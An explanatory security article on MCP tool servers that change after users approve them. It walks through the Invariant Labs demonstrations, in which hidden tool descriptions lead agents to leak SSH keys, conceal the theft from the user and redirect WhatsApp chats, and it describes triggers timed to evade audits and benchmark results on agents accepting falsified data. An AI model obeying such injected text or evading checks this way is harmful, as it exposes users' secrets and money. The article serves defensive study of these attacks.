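# Remote tool servers that change after AI agents have come to trust them

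## What does a user approve when an agent connects to a remote tool server?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. The model produces only text, so to search a mailbox or book a flight it needs tools, which are functions that other software runs and whose output returns to the model as text. Developers used to connect these functions to models by hand, one at a time. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI applications discover and call external tools, and most of the industry has since adopted it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's development kits.

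Many agent tools run on other people's servers. A user approves a server once, but its operator can change it at any time afterwards, and an attacker who takes over its domain name or internet route can answer in its place. How serious either event is depends on what the user approved.

MCP has three components. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as a chat program or a code editor, and it manages the model's session and permissions. A client is the part of the host that connects to one server and passes that server's messages to the model. The server provides the tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant for a flight from London to New York. The airline booking system runs a server with tools for searching flights, choosing seats, reserving and paying. The client requests the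 server's list of tools, calls the flight search, and returns the results to the host, where the model turns them into a reply.

### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's own machine. The client starts it as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the text channels that every program has. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now houses MCP, says the protocol began with this case, one desktop application talking to one local process. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the client reaches it over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that ordinary websites use.

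Local and remote servers give the operator different kinds of power. A local server's code can reach the user's files, network and credentials, but it sits on the user's disk, where somebody can read it or keep an old version. A remote server has no direct access to the disk. It receives what the client sends, and can otherwise act on the user's affairs only through credentials it holds and the text it feeds to the model. The user has its address but not its code. The distinction is not absolute, since a local server may do little more than pass requests to a service elsewhere. Both kinds are common. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all of MCP's official public registry in August 2026 and found 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records. Of those records, 73.1% declared a package to install and 35.9% a remote address, so some declared both.

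### One connection, from address to answer

*Tools* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol specification, uses a weather service as its example. Suppose a user adds that service to an assistant.

To connect, the user first pastes the server's URL into the application's settings or picks a catalogue entry that contains it. At this point the screen shows a name, perhaps a logo, and sometimes the host name, and the model has not yet received anything from the server.

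If the server requires authorisation, the application opens a browser page with a login form and a list of permissions, where the user logs in and grants access. The client then receives a token, usually a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. The model takes no part in this process. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the parties involved as the user, the host, its clients, the servers, an authorization server and downstream services, not all of which appear on the form. Some operators omit authorisation. Errico and colleagues cite a count by Knostic, a security company, of more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet with no authentication enabled.

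Next the client sends a `tools/list` request. Before the July 2026 revision of the protocol, this request followed a handshake in which client and server agreed on a version and opened a session. The revision removed both the handshake and the session, so each request is now independent of the others and any machine behind the server's address can answer it, according to the release post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. The server replies with a definition of each tool, which contains a name (`get_weather`), a description ("Get current weather information for a location") and an input schema that lists and describes the parameters the tool accepts. The definition may also include a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations, which are hints about how the tool behaves. The user ordinarily sees none of this exchange.

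The client then places the definitions in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. An application may show the user only a list of tool names, or just the server's name, while the model reads the full description and the note attached to every parameter, which it needs to decide when a tool fits and how to fill in the arguments. The client fetches these definitions repeatedly. The weather server's list has a freshness period of 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes), during which the client may reuse its copy, though the client can ignore this hint, according to the *Caching hints* page for the Model Context Protocol's Python development kit. Over weeks of use, a client may fetch the definitions hundreds of times, but the user approved the server before only the first few of those fetches, at most.

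When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model selects `get_weather` with "New York" as the argument, and the client sends the call. Depending on the application, the user sees a confirmation prompt with the tool's name and arguments, a small sign that a tool is running, or nothing.

Finally the server returns a tool result, in this example a few words about temperature and cloud. The client adds it to the context, and the model writes an answer, which the user reads. Some applications let the user expand the raw result, but the task continues whether or not they do. Results can also contain images, audio, links and embedded documents. A server may also reply with a request for more input, which lets its operator question the user through the assistant's own interface in the middle of a call. The specification's example is a form that asks for the user's GitHub username.

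### What the one approval covers

A user who adds a server trusts its operator, meaning whoever controls the running server. The displayed name is weak evidence of who that is, because operators choose it themselves. The specification warns that server names may not be unique and that clients should not rely on them to tell servers apart. The user also trusts the domain name, assuming that the address will keep leading only to that operator's machines.

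The user approves the tool definitions, which the model will read and the user mostly will not. The user also approves the code behind them, which the user of a remote server cannot read at all. No technical link ties the definitions to the code. A tool described as returning the current weather could keep a log of every location anyone asks about, and its definition would be the same. Finally, the approval covers every result the server sends, including those it will send next year.

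An approval given once extends to behaviour that does not yet exist, because the client stores a URL and, where there was a login, a token, neither of which is derived from the server's code. The operator can rewrite the code completely and the URL and token will still work, so the client has no reason to ask the user again. A hostile change made after approval, which practitioners call a rug pull, therefore needs no fresh consent. The token's permissions limit which of the user's data its holder can obtain, but not what the holder does with the data afterwards. Kraishan also points out that a remote host keeps any credential it receives on infrastructure the user does not control. Clients can detect some later changes by pinning, which means recording a value such as a hash of the tool definitions at approval and flagging any deviation from it, but a hash of the definitions does not cover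 the server's code or the results its tools return.

An application can ask the user to approve each call, which helps against some threats, such as an obviously destructive command. But the prompt appears before the server has answered, so the user approves only a tool name and some arguments. Both can look unremarkable, and at that point only the server's operator knows what the result will be.

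### Why text from a server can act as an instruction

This matters more because models do not reliably treat a server's text purely as information. A language model receives the application's instructions, the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from data. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text that reaches the model as data but leads it to follow the attacker's instructions.

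Errico and colleagues describe a hypothetical support agent connected to the MCP server of Intercom, a customer-service platform. A customer files a ticket saying that, to debug a problem, the agent should pull all the logs from every data warehouse it can access, zip them and upload them to an outside address. The agent opens the ticket as part of its normal work and may treat the request as part of the job. Intercom's server works properly throughout and only delivers the ticket. An attack is easier for someone who controls the server, because they can write the result directly instead of relying on the agent to find a planted ticket.

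Definitions can carry an injection too, and they help the attacker by entering the context before the model has called anything. They are also supposed to influence the model. For example, the specification's design advice suggests that a shopping-basket tool's description state when baskets expire. A filter that rejected every description with guidance in it would reject many honest ones. Kraishan's scanner searches for more specific patterns: text that overrides earlier instructions, orders to conceal an action from the user, and demands to read credential files before doing anything else. Kraishan still had to exempt defensive wording, such as a warning never to treat something as an instruction, because it resembles the attack.

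Results are harder to review in advance because they do not exist until the agent calls the tool. An output schema constrains their form. If the schema requires a text field named "conditions", both "partly cloudy" and an instruction for the model to forward the user's mail pass validation.

The harm also isn't confined to the server that sent the text. According to the Model Context Protocol specification's overview, *Architecture* (2026), one host can run several clients, which is meant to keep the connections separate. But when a host gives one model tools from several servers, the tools' definitions and results enter the same context. An instruction from the weather service can then lead the model to call the mailbox server, which receives a properly authorised request from the user's own client.

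### What the specification requires

The current revision of MCP is dated 28 July 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation still described it as the latest on 3 September. Like other internet standards, it separates what implementers MUST do from what they SHOULD do. SHOULD marks a recommendation that implementers may set aside for good reason.

The current Model Context Protocol specification recommends always keeping a human in the loop who can refuse a tool call. Applications should make clear which tools the model has, signal when one runs, and ask for confirmation. Clients should also show users a tool's inputs before sending them. The protocol prescribes no particular interface for any of this. Older revisions use broader language. Under the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), users must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations. The March 2025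 revision, reproduced by Glama (2025), requires hosts to obtain consent before invoking any tool. It is hard to see how users could understand the operations of a server whose code they cannot inspect.

A stricter rule applies to annotations, which clients MUST treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The page on tools doesn't define when a server counts as trusted, so in practice the user's original approval may have to serve as the test, and the exception would then cover much of what the rule is meant to restrict. A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes how an application might approve a tool automatically if a trusted server marks it as read-only, and ask for confirmation if the server marks it as destructive. An operator who has already gained that trust could remove the confirmation prompt by relabeling a destructive tool as read-only.

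The tool list may change over time, and the specification provides a notice that servers can send when it does. The server must have declared that it sends such notices, and even then it only SHOULD send them. The client must have opened a subscription and opted in to this type of notice. The changelog, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), lists this requirement as new in July. The notice in the specification's example prompts the client to fetch the list again without naming a tool or describing the change, and the page does not require anyone to inform the user. Clients may also ignore the notice, as one user complained of the code editor Cursor in a forum thread titled *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*. The notice suits an honest operator who has added a tool, but a dishonest one can withhold it. It also doesn't cover changes to a tool's code or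 results that leave the list the same.

### What a registry checks

Users who cannot judge a server may be reassured to find it in the official MCP registry, the public catalogue that maps server names to packages or internet addresses. When someone publishes a server there, the registry checks their right to use its name. To publish under `io.github.domdomegg`, an example in the registry's README on pkg.go.dev, a person must log in to GitHub as domdomegg or publish from an automated job in that account's repositories. To publish under a name based on a domain, they must prove they control the domain through a DNS record or over HTTP.

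The official Model Context Protocol registry lists servers without requiring a code review. According to its documentation, the maintainers leave security scanning to the wider ecosystem, though they can manually remove spam and malicious servers. Catalogues built on the registry may add their own checks. For example, GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells publishers to email a request for inclusion in GitHub's catalogue after publishing to the official registry.

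Errico and colleagues worry that a listing in the official registry gives users a false sense of security, and the structure of the registry's records supports this concern. None of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no field for one. A user can therefore look up which account or domain published a remote server and where it is supposed to run, but not how its tools were described on the day of approval.

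## How can a tool server change after it has been approved?

A rug pull is a hostile change to a tool or server after the user has approved it. The term comes from the idiom "pull the rug out from under someone" and was used for cryptocurrency fraud before it was applied to AI tools. *From Viral to Void* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) describes the cryptocurrency scheme. A team issues a token, waits until investors have put enough money into the pool where it trades, then withdraws the money and leaves them with tokens they cannot sell. In a "hard pull" the team takes everything at once, and in a "soft pull" it drains the funds gradually as the project fails.

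In one variant of the fraud, the token runs through a proxy contract, a program at a fixed address on the blockchain that passes each request to a second program. The team can secretly replace the second program with a malicious one while investors keep using the same address. A remote tool server has this structure by default, since the user approves an address and the operator decides what runs behind it.

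Silent drift is a broader term that covers any change in what a server advertises or does while its name and other identifiers stay the same. It includes most rug pulls and much ordinary maintenance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same test inputs to 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Of 59 tools, 7 began returning different responses even though the researchers had pinned the version numbers. Three of those 7 did so after a reinstall of the same versions, which suggests that something not fixed by the version number had changed. Such a change is not evidence of an attack. Tool lists also change for legitimate reasons. A reply in the *MCP* thread on Cursor's forum mentions servers that reveal most of their tools only after the user logs in, or that add tools for the programming framework they detect in the user's project.

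### The Invariant Labs demonstrations

Invariant Labs, a company that researches AI agent security, described the MCP version of the rug pull in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) points out that even if a client asks for approval at installation, the server can change a tool's description afterwards. The post's two experiments tested what a hostile description can do once a model reads it, which is a slightly different matter.

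In one experiment, the researchers gave the code editor Cursor a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read the file where Cursor keeps its server settings, often including credentials, and the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other machines. The model was then supposed to pass the contents in an extra parameter called `sidenote` and hide this by explaining how addition works. Cursor's agent followed the instructions, and the confirmation dialog did not show the key. In the other experiment, the researchers wrote in an adding tool's description that the email tool on a separate, trusted server had to send every message to one particular address. The agent sent the user's mail there even when the user had named a different recipient.

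Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined such a description with an actual change after approval. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and to their own server, which had a tool called `get_fact_of_the_day`. At installation, the tool's description said only that it returned a random fact. From the server's second launch onward, the description included instructions to change every WhatsApp message the agent sent by replacing the recipient with a given phone number and appending the user's earlier chats.

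Cursor's agent followed these instructions without calling the fact tool. The WhatsApp server worked correctly throughout and received what looked like an ordinary request to send a message. The user got a confirmation dialog, but it showed an unfamiliar number and the word "Hi", because a long run of spaces had pushed the chat history out of view to the right. Running the hostile server in a sandbox would not have helped, because it contributed only text to the attack. With a remote server, the attack would not have required a second launch, because the operator could have sent the new description at the next fetch.

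Neither post reports how often the attacks succeeded when repeated, and the screenshots come from a single application. The attacks were also demonstrations rather than incidents, a difference that later literature has blurred. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the WhatsApp case a real-world example and describes whatsapp-mcp as the malicious project. According to Invariant Labs, whatsapp-mcp was the trusted server, and the researchers had deployed the malicious one themselves.

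### Four changes to one server

The WhatsApp demonstration depended on a changed tool definition. An operator can also change the code behind the definition, the results the tool returns, or the address a registry name points to. The invented case below shows how these changes differ.

A small firm connects its assistant to a remote server at billing.example. The server has one tool, `get_invoice`, which takes an invoice number and returns the supplier, the amount, the due date and the bank account to pay. To look up invoices, the server holds a token that lets it read the firm's accounting system. The assistant can also read the firm's mailbox and prepare bank transfers. The firm's bookkeeper approves the server in March, and the changes happen in June.

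The operator can change a tool's definition. Suppose it adds an optional parameter to `get_invoice` and, in a note, asks the model to fill it with recent emails to and from the supplier, supposedly to match the invoice to the right order. The model may well comply by opening the mailbox and copying the emails into the call. The firm's correspondence then leaks through a tool that the bookkeeper approved for looking up invoices. The operator could instead add a second tool. Errico and colleagues observe that almost all host applications enable newly added tools automatically. In their example, an update to a remote server adds a `delete_repository` tool, which the agent can use immediately without the user's knowledge.

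The client can see all of this, because it has to receive the new text before the model can follow it. If it kept a copy or hash of the definition from March, it can detect the change, but MCP does not require it to check. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) changed a tool's description between the first and second fetch on servers built with three independently developed libraries. The protocol did not force a new approval in any of these cases.

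The operator also has some control over when clients see a change, because it sets the list's freshness period. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results* lets the operator change the list before that period ends. Clients get the new text quickly if the period is short, but some may keep using the old definition for a while if it is long.

The code behind a tool can change while the tool's definition stays the same. In this case, `get_invoice` keeps its description and parameters and still returns the correct invoice, but on every call the new code also uses the accounting token to download the firm's whole ledger and send a copy to an outsider. The outsider gets the firm's price lists, its customers' names and everything else the token gives access to.

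Here the client can observe almost nothing. The definition matches its hash and the result is correct, though the reply may take a little longer. Chen and colleagues compare a tool's responses to test inputs with responses recorded earlier, and they say this method cannot detect theft that leaves the responses unchanged. In *ETDI*, a proposal for signed tool definitions, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) say the fundamental issue in rug pulls is that server-side code can change.

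Their example is a tool called "Daily Wallpaper". Weeks after approval, it begins to search the user's Documents folder for financial files and upload them, while still reporting its version as 1.0. This behavior fits a program on the user's machine better than a remote server, which would have to get the model to fetch the files. A remote server abuses the access it already has, which for billing.example is the accounting token.

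A server can start returning false results after it has been approved. For example, it might replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's on every invoice above €10,000. The amount, date and supplier's name are still correct, and the account number is well formed, so the result passes any check of its structure. The assistant then prepares a transfer, and the firm pays the attacker. New code is the obvious cause of a false result, but somebody can also cause one by tampering with the database the server reads, without changing the code.

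A tool's result can also carry instructions. Errico and colleagues built a remote server with one tool that returned programming documentation and another, `send_feedback`, for comments. When an agent submitted feedback, the server replied with an ID and a timestamp. The reply then claimed that the user's company also required the full contents of configuration files and information about every other connection, to be sent through the same tool. The equivalent at billing.example would be an invoice that ends by asking for the firm's other bank details.

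Instructions in tool results may work less well than instructions in tool definitions. In a second WhatsApp experiment, Invariant Labs used no hostile server and hid the instructions in an incoming message, which reached the model as a tool result. The text from the first experiment worked only after the researchers disguised it as part of the surrounding data, and the attack then took the user's contacts instead of the chat history. The researchers hypothesize that developers have trained models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions.

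The client receives every result in full but has nothing to compare it with. Unlike a tool's definition, which should stay the same from day to day, results such as invoices are expected to differ. If the client kept earlier results, it could detect that a supplier's account number had changed since the last invoice. That would justify a phone call to the supplier but would not prove fraud, because suppliers sometimes change banks.

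The address listed for a server in a registry can change. Suppose the registry lists the server as `io.github.billing-example/invoices`, and whoever controls that GitHub account publishes a new version of the record that points to billing-cloud.example. The registry's ownership check succeeds. Clients that stored the old URL keep using it, but the change affects new users, people who reinstall, and any client that looks up the name again.

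If the bookkeeper's client does so, it sends the new machine its invoice numbers and any access key it automatically attaches to requests. Whoever runs that machine also chooses the definitions, the code and the results from then on. The ledger may still be safe because the accounting token is still at billing.example, unless one party controls both hosts. A client can easily detect this change by comparing the new host name with the one it stored, but the name alone doesn't show whether the operator has merely switched hosting companies. If an attacker takes over the domain billing.example itself, the host name stays the same and the comparison misses the change.

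### Who makes the change

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists post-approval mutation as an attack by a tool's developer. That is too narrow, since anyone who gains control of the running server can also change the tool. In the wallpaper example, Bhatt and colleagues allow that the change could come from either the provider or an attacker who has broken into the server.

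Some operators are hostile from the start. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who launches a working, well-documented service, waits until users depend on it, and then adds a backdoor or steals credentials through a remote update. A good record offers little protection against such an attacker, who behaves well at first to gain trust. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish this attacker from an operator who was sincere at first and turned hostile later. It is unclear which kind of operator was behind postmark-mcp, an email package that began copying its users' mail in September 2025.

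A buyer can acquire the same trust without earning it. When billing.example changes hands, the new owner may get the domain, the GitHub account, the code and every customer's accounting tokens. The buyer passes any ownership check because it is the owner. MCP has no message that tells users about a sale, and the bookkeeper's approval carries over to a company she may never have heard of.

An intruder controls the server without the owner's knowledge and usually wants to stay hidden. The operator's staff might notice an odd tool description, so an intruder has reason to leave the tool definitions alone and change the server's code or the results it returns. Users depend mainly on the operator to discover the break-in and tell them. An insider, such as an employee who can install new code on the server, has legitimate credentials and knows which customers are worth stealing from. Colleagues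 who review code changes may catch an insider, but a one-person service has nobody else to review them.

In the remaining case, the operator hasn't changed anything. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that MCP servers often rely on libraries maintained by volunteers, and that a compromised library can plant a backdoor in the server. If billing.example uses such a library to read PDF invoices, an attacker who controls the library can copy every invoice without the operator knowing.

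These five causes can look identical to the client. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, explains that this is because MCP doesn't require cryptographic proof of a server's identity, so clients have to trust a URL or a local path. Even such a proof would do little against a buyer or an insider, who may hold the genuine keys.

### Triggers, and why one review is not enough

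The operator of a hostile server can write a condition, or trigger, that sets when the hostile behaviour begins and whom it affects. The simplest trigger is a date, such as the day after a scheduled audit. Another is a number of calls. *MCPShield* (2026) tests a defence with a weather server that keeps its harmless tool list but switches to malicious tools at a random point between the 5th and 15th call. In *TrustShiftProbe*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) also model a server that turns hostile after a set number of calls.

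The content of a conversation can also be a trigger. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an attack in which a tool description tells the model to forward the whole conversation once the user types a chosen phrase, such as "thank you". The trigger could also be a pattern that suggests valuable data, such as an API key or the name of an internal project. A careful reader could find such a trigger in the tool description, but could not see one in a remote server's code.

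Remote servers are especially able to target particular customers, because one operator answers everyone's requests. If users log in, the server can identify each account from its token, and the network address may reveal the user's employer. Since July, according to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), clients should also identify themselves in every request, and an example on the Model Context Protocol blog includes the application's name and version number. These details have legitimate uses, but they also help an operator recognise a security scanner that identifies itself. According to the same changelog, tool lists no longer vary from one connection to another, but a client cannot tell whether another customer received a different list.

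Suppose an auditor opens a test account at billing.example in May, calls `get_invoice` 200 times and compares the answers with invoices whose contents are known. Every answer is correct. But the operator has set the server to falsify bank accounts only from 1 June, and only for customers who pay more than €50,000 a month. The auditor's report is accurate about the test account in May, but the bookkeeper can't learn anything from it about her own account in June. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) makes the general point that a server may behave entirely differently after an audit than it did during the audit, because MCP does not tie tool descriptions to a fixed version.

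More testing of the same kind has limited value. If a server's operator cheats one customer in a hundred, chosen at random, an auditor with fifty test accounts still has a 60% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of seeing no hostile behaviour. If the operator recognises the test accounts and treats them honestly, that chance is 100%, however many accounts the auditor uses.

Reviews can still be useful, because a trigger works only if the server can distinguish a review from ordinary use. Checks are much harder for the operator to recognize when they use real customers' accounts, come at unannounced times and make ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues apply part of this reasoning by secretly choosing their test inputs from a larger set, so that the operator cannot prepare answers for a known few. Triggers also limit the attacker, who steals less the longer the server waits or the more customers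 it spares.

### An honest update and an innocent bug

Suppose billing.example really does introduce a fraud check in June. To run it, the developers need to know what the firm ordered, so they add a parameter to `get_invoice` and ask the model to fill it from the firm's correspondence with the supplier. They announce the change in a newsletter, which the bookkeeper doesn't read. The new definition could match the hostile one word for word.

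Whether this counts as a rug pull depends on the definition. Bhatt and colleagues require a malicious alteration, so by their definition it doesn't. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* describes a tool that changes after the user grants permission, turning approved access into unauthorised capabilities. That definition doesn't require bad intent and could cover the fraud check. The narrower definition is better for counting attacks, since otherwise every ambitious product update would count as one. But it is a poor rule for a client, which cannot observe motives. The bookkeeper agreed in March to send invoice numbers to billing.example, and in June her assistant is sending emails there. The client should ask her again, whatever the developers intended.

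A bug can be mistaken for an attack. Because a faulty cache has confused two customers, `get_invoice` returns another firm's invoice. The bookkeeper has never seen the bank account on it, and she suspects fraud. Errico and colleagues report a similar problem at Asana, which makes project-management software, where a bug in the MCP server exposed data across different customers. Such a bug can do real harm, just as an attack can. Strangers may be reading this firm's invoices too, and a payment may go to the wrong company.

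Most of the evidence that could show whether this was a bug or deliberate is outside the client. The server's logs might show a fault, and the strange account might belong to another customer's genuine supplier. Until the operator or an investigator produces such evidence, the invoice fits either explanation, and a dishonest operator will say it was a bug. The bookkeeper should stop the payment and disconnect the server in either case, but the cause matters when she decides whether to reconnect it.

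## Do agents notice when a trusted server turns hostile?

The bookkeeper saw the wrong invoice, but when an agent processes invoices alone, only the model reading each result can notice that something has changed. In tests, models resist most attempts to make them fetch secrets but usually accept false data.

TrustShiftProbe, the August 2026 benchmark by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, tests whether agents notice when a server turns hostile partway through a session. The server returns honest results before call N and results altered by the attacker from call N onward. If N = 0, the server is hostile from the start. The change depends only on the number of calls, not on anything the user or agent writes.

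The attacker controls only this server and cannot edit the user's request or the application's instructions, intercept other servers' messages, or read the model's hidden reasoning. The tool definitions never change, so pinning them would not help.

### Nine ways to alter a result

Rostamzadeh and colleagues sort the alterations into three families. In a structural violation, the result still has a valid format, but information is missing. This family has four variants:

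- **Stateful service denial:** the server starts returning an empty list, or stops answering in time.
- **Verification metadata omission:** the server removes a label, such as a privacy policy field, that tells the agent which data to withhold. The agent then shows the user data it should have redacted.
- **Partial authorization failure:** the server reports success but leaves out the handling restrictions that a fully authorised reply would contain, and the agent passes on restricted material.
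- **Dependency hijack:** the server imitates a failure in a service or library it relies on, and the answer arrives cut short.

In semantic corruption, the result is complete but false:

- **Semantic reversal:** "in stock" becomes "out of stock", or a failed test becomes a passed one.
- **Entity spoofing:** the user asks about one company's shares, and the server returns genuine figures for another company.
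- **Continuous feature drift:** the server moves its numbers a little further from the truth with each call.

In scope expansion, the server tries to reach beyond its own job:

- **Tool scope escalation:** a result leads the agent to fetch something unrelated to the task, such as the user's SSH keys, in a single step.
- **Cross-tool lateral movement:** the server collects a secret in small pieces over many calls, so that no single message is large enough to alert a monitor.

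The secrets and their destinations were placeholders, so no real data leaked during the tests.

### What the six models did

Rostamzadeh and colleagues had GPT-4o write 360 tasks, ten for each variant in each of four domains: financial analysis, location navigation, browser automation and code repository management. The tools used live services, and the attack software altered the replies before the agent received them. Every task required several tool calls, with a limit of 15 per session. The researchers fixed N for some tasks and chose it at random for others.

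GPT-4o also recorded the honest and altered values for each task, so a program could judge the agent's final answer by matching it against them. An attack succeeded if the agent adopted the altered value, and failed if the agent answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation. Two of the researchers rechecked a random sample by hand and reported high agreement, but gave no figure.

Sessions in which the agent never received an altered result did not count, which is a sensible precaution because faulty test software can badly distort such rates. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), the reported success rate of attacks on a small Llama model fell from 62.8% to 0% after the test software was corrected. Much of the original figure came from flawed scoring and from attack texts that had never reached the model.

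Across all six models, TrustShiftProbe's attacks succeeded in 69.5% of the sessions that counted. The success rate was lowest for GPT-5, at 60.2%, followed by 69.2% for o4-mini, 69.5% for Qwen3.5 Flash, 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, 73.8% for Grok 4.3 and 74.1% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 date from 2025.

Success rates varied far more between attack variants than between models. Entity spoofing succeeded in 79.5% to 94.6% of sessions, depending on the model, and semantic reversal in 67.5% to 100%. Tool scope escalation succeeded in at most 11.4%. Cross-tool lateral movement ranged from 0% for GPT-5 to 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Each figure is based on at most 40 tasks, so a single session can shift it by 2.5 percentage points or more.

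The overall success rate is an imperfect measure of how gullible the models are. Service denial succeeded at least 94.3% of the time against every model, but even a suspicious agent can't answer correctly from an empty list. The agent also had only one server to ask, so some of the false values would probably have fooled a careful person too.

The tasks mostly involved reading data, and none ended in an action that is hard to reverse, such as submitting a payment. Rostamzadeh and colleagues expect the same weakness to do more damage when an action is hard to reverse, but they acknowledge that this has not yet been shown. An agent might check a bank account number before a transfer more carefully than a share price before a summary, and its host might ask the user to confirm the transfer.

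### Does an honest start make the agent more trusting?

Delay helps an attacker get past early checks, as in the May audit of billing.example. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious agent tools, notes that static analysis, which searches code without running it, does not work on tools whose source is unavailable.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues also claim that the honest phase makes the agent itself less wary. They write that the same manipulation on a first call is "far easier to refuse", and they treat the high success rate as direct evidence for this. But they report no results for N = 0, where there is no honest phase, and they leave measuring success at different values of N to future work. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show whether the honest phase made any difference. It could even help the agent by giving it honest results to compare with the false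 ones.

Agents also often accept false results from tools that had no honest phase. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and replaced the correct answer in its results with a plausible wrong one. The models adopted the wrong answer 68.0% of the time. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the rate was roughly half. The 68.0% figure is probably close to TrustShiftProbe's 69.5% by coincidence, since the tasks and scoring differ, but it shows that false results can succeed that often without an honest phase first.

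Models may trust some tools from the first call. Yang and colleagues gave six models wrong outputs from a program that does arithmetic. The models adopted 40.2% of the wrong outputs when they came from a tool call, but only 1.8% when the user supplied them. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools, which may account for some of the gap. The researchers found no comparable gap for web search.

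*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, allows a rough comparison between delayed and immediate attacks. It tested 13 models, nearly all from 2025, against 20 types of attack. In its example of a rug pull, a tool starts inserting hidden commands after several normal calls. Rug pulls succeeded in 28.6% to 57.1% of cases, depending on the model, and 44% on average. Every model's rate is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that there were only seven cases, so the differences between models mean little.

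The same benchmark includes an attack that puts instructions in a tool's results, and its definition doesn't include an initial honest phase. Its average success rate was 42%, almost the same as the rug pull's. This gives no sign that the rug pull's honest phase made a large difference, but the evidence is weak because the tasks and hostile content also differed.

Three models appear in both benchmarks, and all three resisted the rug pulls of Zong and colleagues better than those of TrustShiftProbe. Against GPT-5, the attacks succeeded 28.6% of the time in Zong and colleagues' benchmark and 60.2% in TrustShiftProbe. The corresponding rates were 42.9% and 74.1% for GPT-4.1, and 28.6% and 69.2% for o4-mini. The hostile content may explain much of the gap, since seven of TrustShiftProbe's nine variants falsify or withhold data.

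Models can adjust to a partner's record in some settings. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, had seven models decide whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work, help it or take over. The two histories in each of 36 pairs had the same earlier actions by the model but differed in either the partner's record or the rules behind it. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action in both histories of every pair, and the weakest models did so in 80.6% of pairs.

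However, Chu and Huang told the models how the partner might fail and what each mistake would cost, a warning that an agent connected to billing.example does not get. Given this warning, most models were too cautious. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check on the partner in 29 of the 32 scenarios where checking was not worth the price.

A better test of the claim would copy the design of *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), in which agents play games and can pay to verify a partner's work. It compares an agent that remembers a reliable partner with the same model with no memory of earlier games. If the agent with a memory checks much less, its trust comes from the partner's record. For tool servers, researchers could give agents the same false result with and without earlier honest calls to the server.

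The order of true and false results can also matter. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that agents partly recover when misleading tool feedback comes early and accurate feedback follows, which is the reverse of a rug pull, where accurate results come first. When the misleading feedback persists, agents can do worse than those that receive no feedback.

Even if an honest phase makes a model less careful, the effect may not extend to long periods of good service. TrustShiftProbe puts the honest and hostile calls in one session. At billing.example, the honest period lasts from March to June, and the bookkeeper's agent has no record of it if each session starts with an empty context. The bookkeeper herself remembers those months and may have stopped checking the invoices.

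### Why false data is harder to notice than an instruction

An embedded instruction often conflicts with the user's request. If the bookkeeper asks for an invoice and the result contains an instruction to send the firm's other bank details, the model can detect the mismatch without any information about the supplier. Rostamzadeh and colleagues, like Invariant Labs, also cite the models' training, which may explain why tool scope escalation rarely succeeded.

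A false bank account number, by contrast, fits the request, and the agent called the tool because it did not know the number. The agent can detect the error only by comparing the number with another source.

The models were much more likely to adopt a false answer when it was plausible. When a question asked for the German chancellor, Yang and colleagues could replace the answer with Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, with the invented name "Teslan Fengrave", or with the number 11. Across all questions, the models adopted 68.0% of the plausible answers, 36.9% of the invented or implausible ones and 12.6% of the unrelated ones. They were also more likely to adopt false answers about facts that change quickly, which they are less likely to know.

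Even on questions they had answered correctly without a tool, the models adopted the plausible false answer 56.4% of the time. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results.

Some models mention a conflict in their reasoning but still pass on the false answer. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in sessions where the models had adopted a wrong arithmetic result. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these sessions for one model and 96.0% for the other. Across all the models in the study, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false search or arithmetic results included a warning to the user.

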